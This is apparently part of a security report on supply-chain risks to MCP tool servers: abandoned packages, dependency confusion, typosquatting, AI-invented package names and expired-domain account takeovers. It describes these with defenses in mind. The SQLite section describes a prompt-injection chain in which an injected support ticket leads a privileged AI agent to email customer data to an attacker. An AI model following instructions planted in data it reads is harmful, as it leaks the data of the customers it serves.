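Abandoned remote servers are more likely to go offline than to keep running. *Exposed by Design* (2026) found that 41.6% of confirmed internet-facing MCP servers disappeared between two measurements about 72 hours apart, and attributed this to developers treating them as weekend projects. Some may have moved or been temporarily offline. Users notice when a remote server stops responding, but an abandoned local package keeps working, so they may not realize it is unmaintained.

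### How abandonment could lead to harm

The argument that unmaintained packages are dangerous has four premises: someone will find a flaw, nobody will fix it, users will not notice, and an attacker can replace an absent owner more easily than an active one.

There is good evidence that people find flaws in MCP servers. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) collected 53 vulnerabilities in 45 servers from the US National Vulnerability Database and from security advisories and issues on GitHub. The best objection is that risk depends on what the code does and how much of it there is. The premise is strong for a database server but weak for `retry-lite`, because a helper that counts to three and waits gives an attacker very little to exploit. In Kraishan's regression, the odds of a serious finding nearly doubled each time the number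 of files grew by a factor of about 2.7, although more files also give the scanner more chances of a false alarm.

The reference PostgreSQL server shows how a flaw can go unfixed. It was supposed to give AI models read-only access to a database. It did this by opening a read-only transaction (a group of database commands that ends with a "commit" or a "rollback") and running the model's query inside it. But the server accepted several commands at once, so a query could begin by ending the transaction and then delete every table. Datadog Security Labs give this timeline:

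| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 19, 2024 | The MCP project releases the server with the flaw |
| November 27, 2024 | A researcher reports the flaw |
| April 1, 2025 | A Datadog engineer reports it again and supplies a patch |
| April 9, 2025 | The software company Zed Industries receives the patch and releases a corrected fork |
| May 29, 2025 | The MCP project corrects its source code and archives the server |

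The project had not released the fix to npm when Datadog published its account in August 2025. According to wei's figures, the package still had no new release at the end of May 2026.

Open-source licenses let anyone repair an abandoned package, and Zed Industries repaired this one on the day it received the patch. But its fork has a different package name, so a configuration that names the original never receives the fix. An active maintainer does not guarantee a fix either, since the flaw stayed open for six months before the project archived the server. Snyk's *SQL Injection Affecting sqlite-mcp* (2026) describes a similar problem in an unrelated server, whose developer had corrected the source code but not published a release.

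Download figures suggest that many users do not notice when a package is no longer maintained. Datadog counted 21,000 weekly downloads of the PostgreSQL package in August 2025. Pauly reports 100,059 downloads in November 2025 and 312,391 in one month about five months later. Official documentation may have contributed to these downloads. In April 2026 the README of the MCP project's main repository listed the PostgreSQL and GitHub servers as archived, but its sample configuration still launched both.

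The download figures show that use of the package has grown since it was archived, but not how many people are at risk. Automated tests can download the same package many times a day, and Pauly, who sells a competing product, accepts that the total includes demos and test runs. Some users may also know about the flaw and connect the server only to a database they can do without.

### Hand-over to a hostile maintainer

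Two well-known attacks support the claim that neglected projects are easier to take over. The first involved event-stream, a JavaScript package with more than a million downloads a week. Its author, Dominic Tarr, no longer used it, and in 2018 he gave publishing rights to a stranger who had offered to help. The new maintainer added a dependency called flatmap-stream, and a later release of it contained code to steal bitcoin from users of the Copay wallet. Anyone whose installer accepted that release received the code, even though event-stream itself had not changed again. Nobody discovered the attack until that November.

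The attack on xz, a compression library in most Linux systems, took much longer. A single volunteer, Lasse Collin, had maintained it for years. From 2021, an account named Jia Tan sent useful improvements. Other accounts, probably part of the same operation, complained about slow progress and pressed Collin to share control. Jia Tan became a maintainer and in early 2024 published two releases with a backdoor that could let the attacker run commands on some machines through their remote login service. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, found the backdoor while investigating why logins had become slightly slower. Most stable Linux distributions had not yet adopted the releases.

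But Tarr and Collin both answered their email and granted access willingly. When an owner has disappeared, an attacker has to gain control of the old account or persuade the registry to transfer the package. These attacks are therefore better evidence about overworked owners than about missing ones, and two cases are too few to show how often a hand-over turns out badly.

Activity metrics would have been misleading in both cases. xz gained a second maintainer and more frequent contributions, so a typical health score would have improved as the attack progressed. A new publisher after a long quiet period is a more useful warning sign, especially if that publisher soon adds a dependency. Legitimate hand-overs can look the same, so it helps when the previous owner announces the successor, as the MCP project did for its Slack server. An owner who has lost interest may protect users better by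 archiving the package than by giving it to the first volunteer.

### The archived SQLite server

The reference SQLite server lets an AI model read and change a small database. Its last release came out on April 25, 2025, and the MCP project archived the code on May 29. The maintainer olaservo explained, in reply to a proposal for stricter checks on SQL commands, that the project had archived the server "to reduce maintenance overhead" and focus on fewer servers.

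Trend Micro's *Why a Classic MCP Server Vulnerability Can Undermine Your Entire AI Agent* describes an MCP server with an SQL injection flaw, which lets an attacker slip database commands into ordinary text. The server's tool for changing data accepts only a complete SQL statement, with no separate place for values, so an AI support agent has to paste a customer's message into the statement to save it. A customer can write a message that ends the statement early and adds another one. In Trend Micro's example, the added statement creates a support ticket containing instructions for an AI model. When a more privileged agent later reads the ticket, it follows the instructions and emails customer data to the attacker.

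Trend Micro reported the flaw to Anthropic on June 11, 2025, thirteen days after the server was archived. Anthropic replied that the report was out of scope because the server was an archived demonstration, and it planned no patch. That defense is reasonable, since the project had always presented the server as an example and not as a product, but the package stayed available to people who had never read the warning. The risk to them depends on how they use it. It is low for someone who keeps a private list of recipes in the database, because no text from strangers reaches it.

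Trend Micro's claim that users had forked the SQLite server more than 5,000 times greatly overstates what is known about its use. Ecosyste.ms recorded 4,817 forks in early May 2025 for the whole repository, which then held all 20 reference servers. Forking on GitHub copies the entire repository, so a person who wanted only the filesystem server also received the SQLite code. Many developers fork a repository just to propose a change and never run the copy.

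Package downloads are a better guide, though imperfect. The listing for *mcp-server-sqlite* on DepScope, an automated checker, showed 8,890 downloads a week in April 2026. DepScope also rated the package "safe to use", with no known vulnerabilities and full marks for security. The directory AI Tools Atlas credited the server with protection against SQL injection and "ongoing maintenance and updates". Both assessments are wrong about a flaw that Trend Micro had described publicly.

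In May 2026 PyPI still offered the April 2025 release, with a notice that no new releases were expected. The release predates Trend Micro's report, so it still has the flaw, and `uvx mcp-server-sqlite` will install it. The server is archived but still has an owner, who answered the report and declined to act. Model Context Protocol advises users of its reference servers to pin an exact version and update the pin when a security fix appears, but for this server that update would never come.

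Users can repair their own copy or switch to a derivative. One derivative, *SQLite MCP Server (Upgraded)*, had fixed the injection flaw and included tests for it by September 2025, according to its developer. Switching means giving a new maintainer's code access to the database, so users should review that code and find out who can publish updates to it.

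## Dependency confusion and other mistaken package names

Installers can fetch a stranger's package instead of the one the developer chose, because most installers identify a package by its name alone and two registries can use the same name for different code. The best-known attack of this kind is dependency confusion, in which an installer takes a public package in place of a private one with the same name.

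### The conditions for dependency confusion

Take Northpier, an invented shipping company that writes its own MCP servers. The servers sign in to internal databases with a package called `northpier-login`, which the company keeps on a private registry. An attacker can replace this package if four conditions hold:

1. The company uses a private package name.
2. The same name is free on a public registry, so anyone can register it there.
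3. The installer looks in both registries.
4. The installer's rule for choosing between two copies prefers the public one.

Package managers usually install the copy with the highest version number, so attackers give theirs a number such as 99.0.0, which no real release is likely to reach.

A simpler variant doesn't require the last two conditions. SLSA, a framework for securing software supply chains, describes builds that are not configured to use the private registry. Such a build looks for the package only in the public registry and fails with an error if nobody has registered the name there. Once an attacker registers it, the build succeeds and installs the attacker's code.

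Tool servers are prone to this variant because the host starts the launcher, and users rarely see which registry it searches. Suppose Northpier has set its private index (Python's word for a registry) in `pip.conf`, pip's configuration file. According to Astral's *Compatibility with pip and pip-tools*, uv does not read that file or pip's environment variables. If a colleague starts an internal server with uvx and no other settings, uvx will search only PyPI.

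### One lookup under pip, uv and npm

Suppose the private registry has `northpier-login` 1.4.0, an attacker has published version 99.0.0 under the same name, and the server accepts any version from 1.4.0 up.

| Installer and settings | Where it looks | Version it installs |
|---|---|---|
| pip, with the private index as an extra | PyPI and the private index, as equals | 99.0.0 |
| uv, with the private index added | The private index, then PyPI only if the name is missing | 1.4.0 |
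| npm, no scope, default registry | The public registry | 99.0.0 |
| npm, no scope, private registry that merges in public versions | The private registry, which offers both versions | 99.0.0 |
| npm, with a scope that points to the private registry | The private registry | 1.4.0 |

According to the pip manual, the rule behind the first row is that pip checks every location, gives none priority and selects the package with the best version number. Pinning the package to 1.4.0 doesn't solve the problem, because the attacker can also publish a 1.4.0 and pip treats two copies of the same version as interchangeable.

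pip's maintainers know about the danger. The source of the pip manual contains a warning that the option `--extra-index-url` is unsafe for private packages. The behavior also has an entry in the public list of vulnerabilities, CVE-2018-20225, with a severity of 7.8 out of 10. Brabban, in *How to get pwned with --extra-index-url*, confirmed that the attack still works and reports that the maintainers have refused to change the rule.

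uv goes through the indexes in order and stops at the first one that has the name, as Astral's *Package indexes* explains. PyPI comes last by default, so uv installs 1.4.0 and never considers 99.0.0.

uv always searches the default index last. If a company makes its own index the default and adds PyPI as an extra, uv will search PyPI first and install 99.0.0. People used to pip can set this up by accident, because uv treats `--index-url` as the default index and searches any `--extra-index-url` before it.

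Whether uv goes on to search PyPI also depends on the error code the private index returns. uv stops at a 401 or 403 (access denied) but moves on to PyPI after a 404 (not found), and users cannot switch this off. An index that returns 404 to hide its packages from people without a login would therefore send those people to the attacker's copy. When a request has no login, some indexes, such as GitLab's, forward it to PyPI themselves. For these indexes, Astral provides the setting `authenticate = "always"`, which makes uv find the login details before it sends a request.

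Developers can also bind a package to one index in their project file. This protects the developers but not people who run the server with uvx, which works outside any project.

The npm client queries only one registry for each package, so an attack on a company with a private registry has to work differently. Include Security's *Dependency Confusion* (2021) traced the problem to the registry server. The security firm put version 1.0.0 of a test package on Verdaccio, a popular program for running a private npm registry, and published version 1.1.0, which opened the Windows calculator, on the public registry. Verdaccio already had the package, but its default settings made it check the public registry too. It sent version 1.1.0 to the client, and the calculator opened on the client's machine.

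A caret range gives only partial protection against this. `^1.4.0` rules out 99.0.0, but the attacker can publish 1.99.0 instead.

A scope is npm's form of namespace, written before the slash in a name such as `@northpier/login`. npm's *scope* states that a scope can point to only one registry. Once Northpier points its scope to its private registry, npm downloads every package in the scope from there, whatever version an attacker has published elsewhere. A machine without this setting still uses the public registry. Hosts may start npx from outside the project folder, so the setting is safer in the user's own npm configuration than in a project file.

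### Birsan's research in 2021

The security researcher Alex Birsan named the attack and made it famous in February 2021. Birsan collected private package names from manifests and other code that companies had exposed by accident. He then published packages under those names on public registries, with high version numbers and code that reported back when somebody installed them.

TechRadar's *Microsoft sounds the alarm over new 'dependency confusion' attack technique* reports that the code reached 35 major technology firms, including Shopify, Netflix, PayPal and Microsoft. AppleInsider's *Researcher breaches Apple, Microsoft, and others with installer attack* reports that the code ran on several machines in Apple's internal network. The companies paid Birsan more than $130,000 in rewards.

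The idea was not entirely new. The vulnerability number for pip dates from 2018, and Naked Security's *How one man silently infiltrated dozens of high-tech networks* (2021) notes that Birsan credited other people with helping or inspiring the work. He added proof that companies with large security teams were exposed. But the 35 firms are only those where his method succeeded, so they don't show what share of all companies had the same weakness.

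### The PyTorch incident of December 2022

The best-documented AI case involves PyTorch, an open-source framework for building AI models. Its nightly builds (daily test versions) depended on the package torchtriton. The project kept torchtriton on its own index, which users were supposed to combine with PyPI, but nobody had registered the name on PyPI.

Someone then did this to PyTorch's nightly builds, and PyTorch (2022) warned on December 31 that anyone who had installed one on Linux with pip between December 25 and December 30 had received the stranger's package. The project had learned of the package at about 4:40 p.m. GMT on December 30. Users of the stable releases were not at risk.

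PyTorch said that PyPI "takes precedence" over its own index, but pip does not prioritize any index, so the attacker's copy presumably had the higher version number.

The package contained a program that collected:

- the machine's name, the user's name, the current folder and the DNS servers
- all environment variables, which often include passwords and access keys
- the system's list of user accounts and its table of known hosts
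- the user's Git settings and everything in the folder for SSH keys
- the first 1,000 files in the user's home folder

It skipped files of 99,999 bytes or more and sent the rest out through encrypted DNS queries, the requests computers use to look up domain names.

The program ran when code imported the triton package, which PyTorch does not do by default, so some people who installed the nightly build may have lost nothing. Blocking install scripts, as npm now does, would not have stopped the program, because it did not run during installation.

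PyTorch removed the affected nightly builds, renamed the dependency to pytorch-triton and registered a dummy package on PyPI so nobody could repeat the attack. It also asked PyPI to delete the malicious version and hand over the old name. Wiz (2022) reports that the package's creator denied any malicious intent and claimed to have deleted the data. Outsiders cannot check these claims, so affected users still had to replace their keys.

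A seven-day minimum release age would probably have blocked this package, which PyTorch discovered after about five days. The delay may work less well for a small company's private package name, because very few people would install the public package with the same name, and perhaps nobody would examine it within the week.

Confirmed cases of dependency confusion against tool servers are hard to find, but attackers have exploited package names in other ways. In 2025 someone published an npm package that impersonated an MCP server for the email service Postmark and secretly copied every outgoing email to the attacker. The attack relied on users mistaking the package for Postmark's own and, unlike dependency confusion, did not require copying the name of a private package.

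### Typosquatting, slopsquatting and unclaimed launcher names

In dependency confusion, the requested package name is correct but the package comes from the wrong registry, whereas three related attacks rely on a wrong name.

| Attack | Source of the mistake | The package the user needed |
|---|---|---|
| Dependency confusion | The installer picks the wrong registry | Exists privately under the same name |
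| Typosquatting | The user mistypes or misremembers the name | Exists publicly under a similar name |
| Slopsquatting | An AI model invents the name | May not exist at all |
| Unclaimed launcher name | Documentation gives a name that nobody registered | Usually exists under another name |

According to npm's *Threats and Mitigations*, npm can detect typosquatting and block the package, but it cannot detect dependency confusion. It has no list of private package names to compare new packages with.

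Typosquatting also covers more than typing errors. In *Beyond Typosquatting*, Neupane, Holmes and colleagues (2023) sorted 1,232 documented attacks into 13 types, including swapping the parts of a name, changing singular to plural, replacing a word with a synonym and adding a term such as "python3". More than half of the cases (722) came from one campaign on RubyGems, the registry for the Ruby language, that changed hyphens and underscores. The collection therefore shows the variety of tricks but is not a reliable measure of how common each one is.

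One type is scope confusion, in which an attacker registers an unscoped name that resembles a scoped one. Northpier's scope would not protect someone who leaves out the `@` and types a hyphen instead of the slash.

According to SLSA, a typosquatter can also publish a faithful copy of the real package and add harmful code in a later update. Users who test the package before that update will find that it works.

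Slopsquatting depends on how often models invent package names. Spracklen and colleagues measured this in *We Have a Package for You!* (2025), using 576,000 code samples from 16 models. Of the packages the models named, 19.7% did not exist, with an average of 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones. The models invented 205,474 different names in total. When the team repeated a prompt, 43% of the invented names recurred consistently, so an attacker can predict which names are worth registering.

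Those models are several generations old, and current ones may invent names far less often. An AI agent can also check whether a name exists before installing it, but that check doesn't help once an attacker has registered the name.

### Aikido's study of unclaimed npx names

In July 2025 Charlie Eriksen of the security company Aikido followed a database library's instructions and ran an npx command for a package that did not exist. Anyone could have registered the name, and npx would then have run their package for every user who followed the same instructions.

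In *npx Confusion*, Eriksen describes a search for more such names. Eriksen extracted the npx commands from every manifest and README in Aikido's full copy of the npm registry, checked which names nobody had registered, and used GitHub's code search to see how widely each command appeared. Aikido registered 14 of the names in July 2025, had 128 by January 2026, and then counted the downloads.

There were 121,539 downloads in seven months, or 3,903 a week on average. Three names accounted for 79% of them. The most downloaded, `openapi-generator-cli`, had 48,356. The real tool is `@openapitools/openapi-generator-cli`, so users had left out the scope. Aikido now holds the shorter name.

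Some downloads came from security scanners and mirrors, which fetch any package. Eriksen estimates that they download each new release 60 to 100 times. With one release for each of the 128 names, that makes 7,680 to 12,800 downloads, or 6% to 11% of the total. Names with several releases would add more, but most of the downloads still look like real requests.

Eriksen's warning of roughly 4,000 compromised machines a week is less convincing, because it counts every download as a different machine. An automated build may run the same command many times a day, so the real number could be far smaller. However, a build server with publishing keys may be worth more to an attacker than many laptops.

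npm's similarity check did refuse some of the names that Aikido tried to register, but it let these 128 through. The prompt that npx shows before installing is little help either, since it gives only a name and a version. A tool server's configuration usually contains `-y`, so its users do not get even that.

The study covers npx commands in general and doesn't count MCP servers separately. Still, people normally set up a tool server by copying an npx command from a README, so the same mistake there would have the same effect.

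Eriksen recommends `npx --no-install`, which runs a package only if it is already on the machine. The user of a tool server checks the package's name and installs it once. After that, a wrong name produces an error instead of a download.

### UpGuard's study of server names

The security company UpGuard (2026) collected 18,000 settings files for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, from public GitHub repositories and looked for naming mistakes in them. Among the MCP server names in these files, it found many near-duplicates, most of which differed only in capitalization. Others had the changed letters that typosquatters exploit, but UpGuard does not say how many.

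The misspellings are weak evidence that MCP users are exposed to typosquatting, though the company treats them as proof. The name of a server in a host's settings is often a label the user made up, like `tides` in the configuration for `harbor-tides`, and the launcher never looks it up. Someone who types `tidse` in a permission rule has a rule that doesn't work, but has not installed anything. A count of misspelled package names after `npx` or `uvx` would be much better evidence.

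In a second, more useful test, UpGuard took 43 brand names from verified servers and searched four catalogs for unverified servers with the same brands in their names. It found 3 to 15 unverified servers for each official one, and together these made up 10% to 16% of all servers in the catalogs. For example, nine remote servers had HubSpot in their names, but only one came from HubSpot.

Most of these servers are probably not malicious. UpGuard acknowledges that developers like to write tools for services they use, and the service's name is the obvious name for such a tool. But a user who searches for HubSpot can choose a stranger's server without misspelling anything, and a malicious server would be hard to distinguish from the rest.

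### Do invented names make dependency confusion worse?

One argument holds that slopsquatting and dependency confusion are more dangerous together than apart. It has four steps:

1. The training data of AI models includes code that companies exposed by accident, and so some private package names.
2. A model may later suggest one of these names as if it were public.
3. Attackers can collect the names that models suggest and register them in bulk, without knowing which are private packages.
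4. The models then suggest those names to developers at the companies that use them.

In this version of the attack, the model supplies the internal package names that Birsan had to research company by company, and it also delivers the malicious package. Companies that train an assistant on their own code could increase the risk, because the training data includes every internal name and the assistant may repeat them to outsiders.

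Each step is plausible, but nobody has documented such an attack. The main unknown is how often the names a model suggests match real private packages. It is easy to get a model to produce convincing internal package names for a well-known company, but a convincing name is not evidence that the package exists.

The argument also often omits the installer's role. If a model suggests `northpier-login` to a Northpier developer whose uv settings put the private index first, the developer gets the real package. Somebody outside the company who follows the same suggestion has no private copy to confuse with the public one, so the attack is ordinary slopsquatting. The combination therefore adds a danger only for companies already open to dependency confusion.

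Attacking those companies does take less effort, but it never took much, since Birsan reached 35 firms without any model. The argument is strongest at scale. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 of the 205,474 invented names matched a private package, each at a different company, and that one in five of those companies had unsafe settings (both rates are hypothetical). An attacker who registered every name would reach about 41 companies without studying any of them. However, uploading 200,000 packages would attract attention, and an attacker who registered only a few hundred would probably reach no companies. The argument is a good reason to fix installer settings, which need fixing anyway.

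### Which condition each defense removes

| Defense | Condition it removes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Registering the private name publicly | The name is free | Each new private name needs another registration |
| An npm scope that points to a private registry | The installer looks in both registries | Machines without the setting |
| One controlled index | The installer looks in both registries | The index may itself merge in public versions |
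| uv's default order | The rule prefers the public copy | A reversed order, or a 404 from the private index |
| Hashes | None, but the installer rejects the wrong file | Launchers usually have no hashes to check |
| PEP 708 | The rule prefers the public copy | The Python community rejected it |

For npm, scopes are the best choice because one registration covers every name inside the scope. GitHub's *Avoiding npm substitution attacks* (2021) advises companies to point the scope to their private registry and reserve it on the public one. A misconfigured machine then gets an error instead of an attacker's package. This works only if people act on the error, and GitHub warns them not to ignore failed builds. Renaming many old packages takes time, so companies may need another defense in the meantime.

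A controlled index is a single registry through which all private and public packages pass. It has to refuse public versions of any private name. Microsoft (2021) added a setting for this to its own package service, and Verdaccio users can switch off forwarding for chosen names. GitHub points out that if a company deletes an old private package, the index may start to serve the public package of that name to any machine that still requests it.

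This defense suits larger organizations, which can also use the index to delay and scan new releases. It protects a tool server only if the host's launcher uses the index, so administrators need to check the settings for npx and uvx as well as for ordinary builds.

Hashes work at a later stage: the installer may still find the attacker's file, but it discards any file whose hash is not on the list. But, as SLSA notes, somebody has to create and update that list. If the installer picks the public copy while a developer is updating a lock file, the lock file will contain the attacker's hash and every later installation will accept the attacker's file.

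*PEP 708* (Stufft, 2023), a formal proposal to the Python community, was an attempt to change the rule for everyone. It proposed that installers stop with an error when they find one name on several indexes, unless the indexes declare that they are offering the same project. Installers cannot refuse all duplicates, because some indexes offer extra builds of public packages for particular hardware.

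PEP 708 needed both indexes and installers to support it. PyPI added a field for the declarations in 2024, but neither pip nor uv used it. A PyPI administrator examined the 880 entries that people had made and found that 813 pointed to a source code repository and only 13 to another index. Moore (2026), in *Proposal*, rejected PEP 708 after three years of provisional acceptance and hopes that index priority, which uv has and pip plans to add, will work better.

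Another participant in that discussion objected that index priority relies on every user to set the order correctly, whereas PEP 708 could have protected people who had never heard of the problem. The objection is fair, and uv's pitfalls with default indexes and 404 responses support it. But index priority already protects more people than PEP 708, because uv is a popular installer that uses it and nobody implemented PEP 708.

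### Registering likely "mcp-" names

Unused package names are harder to defend because they have no owner to reserve them. In 2026 two volunteers started SquatGuard, a project that registers likely server names on PyPI, in the form "mcp-" plus a noun, before attackers can. PyPI's *recent updates for mcp-verify* (2026) dates one of SquatGuard's placeholders to May 4.

Python developers gave the plan a mixed reception in *Slopsquatting for the common good*, a forum thread that one of the volunteers started. Their objections were:

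- **Rules.** Registering names in bulk breaks PyPI's policy on package names, PEP 541. The developer who raised this had once tried something similar and received that answer from PyPI. He suggested asking PyPI's administrators to prohibit the names.
- **Gatekeeping.** Honest developers who want one of the names have to ask the volunteers for it. An attacker can ask too, with a convincing story.
- **False security.** The same danger exists for every name without the prefix. New users would do better to learn that PyPI is not a safe place to install code from at random.
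- **Responsibility.** Checking what a model suggests is the job of the person using the model, not of PyPI.

The volunteer replied that large companies are encouraging people with little technical skill to install software in risky ways, and that a partial defense is better for them than none. This reasonably answers the last two objections but not the first two. Also, anyone who broke into the volunteers' account would gain all the names at once.

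Choosing names is also largely guesswork. Aikido found its 128 names in existing instructions, and even then three of them had most of the downloads. Names from a list of nouns will probably attract even fewer requests. The registries are better placed to do this work because they can see which missing packages people try to install, and they can block a name without giving anyone an account to protect. But they could not block the whole "mcp-" prefix, because many genuine servers use it.

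## Expired-domain takeover of maintainer accounts

In an expired-domain takeover, an attacker registers a maintainer's lapsed domain to gain the accounts tied to it. The attacker can then publish under the package's real name and does not need a lookalike package. Packages with absent maintainers are the easiest targets, because someone who has stopped renewing a domain is also unlikely to notice a strange login.

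### From a lapsed domain to a malicious release

Suppose the author of `retry-lite` joined npm years ago with an email address at a personal domain, `saltmarsh.example`, then changed careers and stopped paying for the domain. According to PyPI's *Preventing Domain Resurrection Attacks*, registrars often give the owner of an expired domain up to 45 days to renew it at the regular price and another 30 days to redeem it for a high fee. They release the domain five days later, and anyone can then register it.

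The new owner doesn't get the author's old email but receives all new email sent to the domain. They can recreate the author's address and use it to reset the npm password. They then log in and publish `retry-lite` 1.4.3, which any installer that accepts `^1.4.0` treats as a routine update. They don't have to break into npm or the author's computer. JFrog's *Npm Package Hijacking Through Domain Takeover* (2022) puts the cost at less than $50.

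The attack needs five conditions, and a different control removes each of them:

| Condition | Control | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker can find the maintainer's address | Hiding addresses | Old releases still show them |
| The domain is free to register | Renewing it, or using an address at a large email provider | Maintainers forget, lose interest or die |
| The registry sends password resets to that address | Checking domains and blocking resets | The check may come too late |
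| The account has no second factor | Requiring one | The attacker may get through account recovery |
| The account can still publish | Removing inactive maintainers | A sole maintainer has no colleague to do it |

The first condition usually holds on npm, because its public records include maintainers' email addresses. GitHub's *npm Registry*, a page of rules for people who report security flaws, treats an address as intentionally public if the publisher chose to make it visible.

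The strongest control in the table is a second factor, meaning a proof of identity besides the password, such as a code from an app or a physical security key. A new domain owner normally has neither. Codes sent by email do not help, because they go to the same mailbox as the password reset. This includes the one-time codes that npm emails to users who have not turned on two-factor authentication.

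An attacker who takes over a lapsed domain may also gain access to a maintainer's accounts outside the package registry. SC Media's *Open source package with millions of downloads vulnerable to account takeover* describes a warning from the security company illustria about an npm package with nearly 4 million weekly downloads. npm allows only one active email address per account, but an attacker could use the old domain to reset the maintainer's GitHub password and then publish malicious packages. Maintainers who give up a domain therefore need to remove its email addresses from every account they have, not just their registry account.

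### The ctx takeover of May 2022

The clearest precedent is ctx, a package on PyPI. Durbin (2022), in *Incident Report*, confirmed on behalf of the Python Software Foundation that the attacker had used an expired domain. The attacker registered the maintainer's email domain at 18:40 UTC on May 14, 2022, and completed a password reset 12 minutes later. The attacker then deleted the original releases and uploaded malicious copies.

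The first malicious `ctx` file was online by 19:18, according to Python Security's *Account Takeover and Malicious Replacement of ctx Project*. Whenever a program created a `Ctx` object, the new code sent all of the process's environment variables to a web application. PyPI removed the last malicious files on May 24. Risky Biz News reports more than 27,000 downloads in the ten days before that.

A lock file with hashes would have rejected the replaced files. A seven-day minimum release age would have helped less than it does against most attacks. The malicious files were available for more than nine and a half days, so users could still have been exposed for the last two and a half.

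### The node-ipc compromise of May 2026

node-ipc is a JavaScript library that lets separate programs exchange messages. It had twelve maintainers on npm, but its original author, who uses the name RIAEvangelist, had published the recent releases. One of the other maintainers, with the account name atiertant, had never released a version of node-ipc.

Carta (2026), in *node-ipc Compromised*, found that the account had published nothing for 1,476 days. Its email address was at atlantis-software.net, the domain of a software company that no longer seems to exist. Ian Ahl, chief technology officer of the security company Permiso, was the first to point publicly to the domain. HEAL Security's *node-ipc npm Package with 822K Weekly Downloads Compromised in Supply Chain Attack* reproduces his dates for the domain, which appear below with times from the registry and security companies.

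| Date (times in UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| April 29, 2022 | atiertant publishes a package for the last time before the attack |
| August 12, 2024 | RIAEvangelist releases node-ipc 12.0.0 |
| January 10, 2025 | atlantis-software.net expires |
| May 7, 2026 | Somebody registers the domain again |
| May 14, 07:26 | Somebody registers the domain that will receive the stolen data |
| May 14, 14:25 to 14:26 | atiertant publishes node-ipc 12.0.1, 9.2.3 and 9.1.6 within 55 seconds |
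| May 14, 16:53 | A public malware record for the three releases appears |

All three releases contained the same 80 KB of disguised code at the end of one file. The project's GitHub repository had no matching commits or tags, so the attacker must have uploaded the packages straight to npm.

The choice of version numbers gave the attack a wide reach. Version 12.0.1 carried the "latest" tag, so anyone who installed node-ipc without specifying a version received it, according to SafeDep's *Compromised node-ipc on npm*. The other two releases reached projects that accept updates within version 9. Carta says projects on versions 10 and 11 were also exposed, but a range such as `^10.0.0` would not install 9.2.3 or 12.0.1.

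The code ran when a program loaded the package through `require`, the older of JavaScript's two loading methods. It copied the environment variables and searched more than 100 locations for SSH keys, cloud credentials, database passwords and similar files. It then compressed the data and sent it out in DNS queries while the host program kept running normally. Like the fake torchtriton package, it needed no install script.

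The malware also looked for the settings of two AI coding assistants, Claude Code and Kiro, including the files that list their MCP servers. These files can contain server credentials, such as the `TIDE_API_KEY` in the example configuration. The documented connection with AI tools is that the attacker wanted their keys. In their analyses, SafeDep and other security companies do not name any AI application or MCP server that depended on node-ipc.

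### Detection, removal and reach

Security companies and volunteers caught the attack quickly. Socket's *Popular node-ipc npm Package Infected with Credential Stealer* (2026) reports that the company's scanner flagged the releases within about three minutes. A GitHub user called nullcharb posted an analysis of the code on the project's issue page, and another user alerted npm within the first hour. Semgrep's *Not Your IPC, but node-ipc* (2026) estimates that the malicious releases were available for about two hours.

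Even a one-day minimum release age would have blocked them. A launcher that follows new releases and rebuilds its dependency tree every 48 hours would have had about a 4% chance of fetching one.

The number of machines that lost data is unknown. SafeDep counted 822,257 downloads of node-ipc in the week before its analysis, or about 9,800 in an average two-hour period. Some of those would have been older, safe versions, but a Thursday afternoon is probably busier than average. Likhith (2026), in *Active Supply Chain Attack*, reports more than 10 million downloads a week, which is hard to reconcile with SafeDep's count or with the 3.35 million a month reported by the security company Upwind.

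Analysts also disagree about whether the code stole data everywhere it ran. The code compared a hash of a file name or path with a stored value. Carta and Likhith concluded that it did nothing unless the two matched, which would mean the attacker had one particular target. Likhith found this check only in 12.0.1 but also found that the file was identical in all three releases, and these findings contradict each other. Socket concluded that the check changed only what the package provided to other code, and that the theft went ahead regardless. Socket's account is more convincing because its team ran the code and recovered the archive it tried to send, although they had set a variable that skipped the first steps. Anyone who loaded one of these releases should assume the code stole their data.

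The public malware record, OSV's *MAL-2026-3744* (2026), lists the correct node-ipc versions, but one of its automated entries wrongly attributes version 9.2.3 to a political protest by the maintainer. That explanation describes a March 2022 incident, when the package's author added code that wiped files on computers in Russia and Belarus.

The node-ipc package is still in use. Snyk's *node-ipc* page no longer lists the malicious versions among recent releases, and it now includes a new release, 14.0.0, dated August 24, 2026. The package now has one maintainer instead of twelve.

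### Evidence about how the attacker got in

Public records show that the atiertant account published the releases, that its email domain had lapsed, and that somebody re-registered the domain and set it up to receive email, but they do not show a password reset. Carta calls the email takeover a working hypothesis and invites npm to correct it. Snyk's *Malicious node-ipc versions published to npm in suspected maintainer account compromise* (2026) treats the domain as a lead, not proof. CSO Online's *Expired domain leads to supply chain attack on node-ipc npm package* (2026) presents the expired domain as the established root cause, which goes further than the evidence supports.

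Socket's version of the theory assumes that the account's recovery address was still at the old domain. It probably was, because npm stores the account's current email address with every release, and the malicious releases have the one at atlantis-software.net.

A copy of atiertant's npm profile lists node-ipc 12.0.0 as nine months old, so the account was already a maintainer around May 2025, a year before the attack. Likhith also suggests that somebody may have added the account specifically for the attack, but the earlier date makes that very unlikely.

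The attacker could also have stolen a login token or infected the maintainer's computer, or the maintainer could have acted deliberately. SafeDep considers deliberate action unlikely because the releases look automated and the code is nothing like the maintainer's earlier work. None of these alternatives explains why an account silent for four years became active a week after an unknown buyer gained control of its email. Takeover through the domain is by far the best explanation, but only npm's logs could confirm it.

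Sources also disagree about the date of the purchase. Carta puts it at March 10, while Ahl and Upwind put it at May 7. On April 29, Carta's own monitoring product warned customers about the account because the domain had lapsed. This supports the later date, since the warning would be odd if somebody had already re-registered the domain in March.

### Counts of exposed npm maintainers

In *What are Weak Links in the npm Supply Chain?*, Zahan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2021) made the first large count of maintainers whose email domains were for sale. They extracted about 93,000 email domains from the records of 1.63 million npm packages, downloaded on June 7, 2021. A bulk search at the registrar GoDaddy marked 5,346 of these domains as available, but when the team looked up 50 of them individually, 33 were not for sale. They then checked all 5,346 by hand and found 2,818 maintainers whose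 domains anyone could buy. Together these maintainers owned 8,494 packages.

Most of the packages were obscure, with an average of 53,000 downloads a year. But 33 popular packages, averaging 11.1 million downloads a year, also had at least one maintainer with a lapsed domain. To show how an attacker could narrow the search, the team started with popular packages that had gone two years without a change and found 15 domains for sale. Buying them would have let an attacker take over accounts with access to 899 packages.

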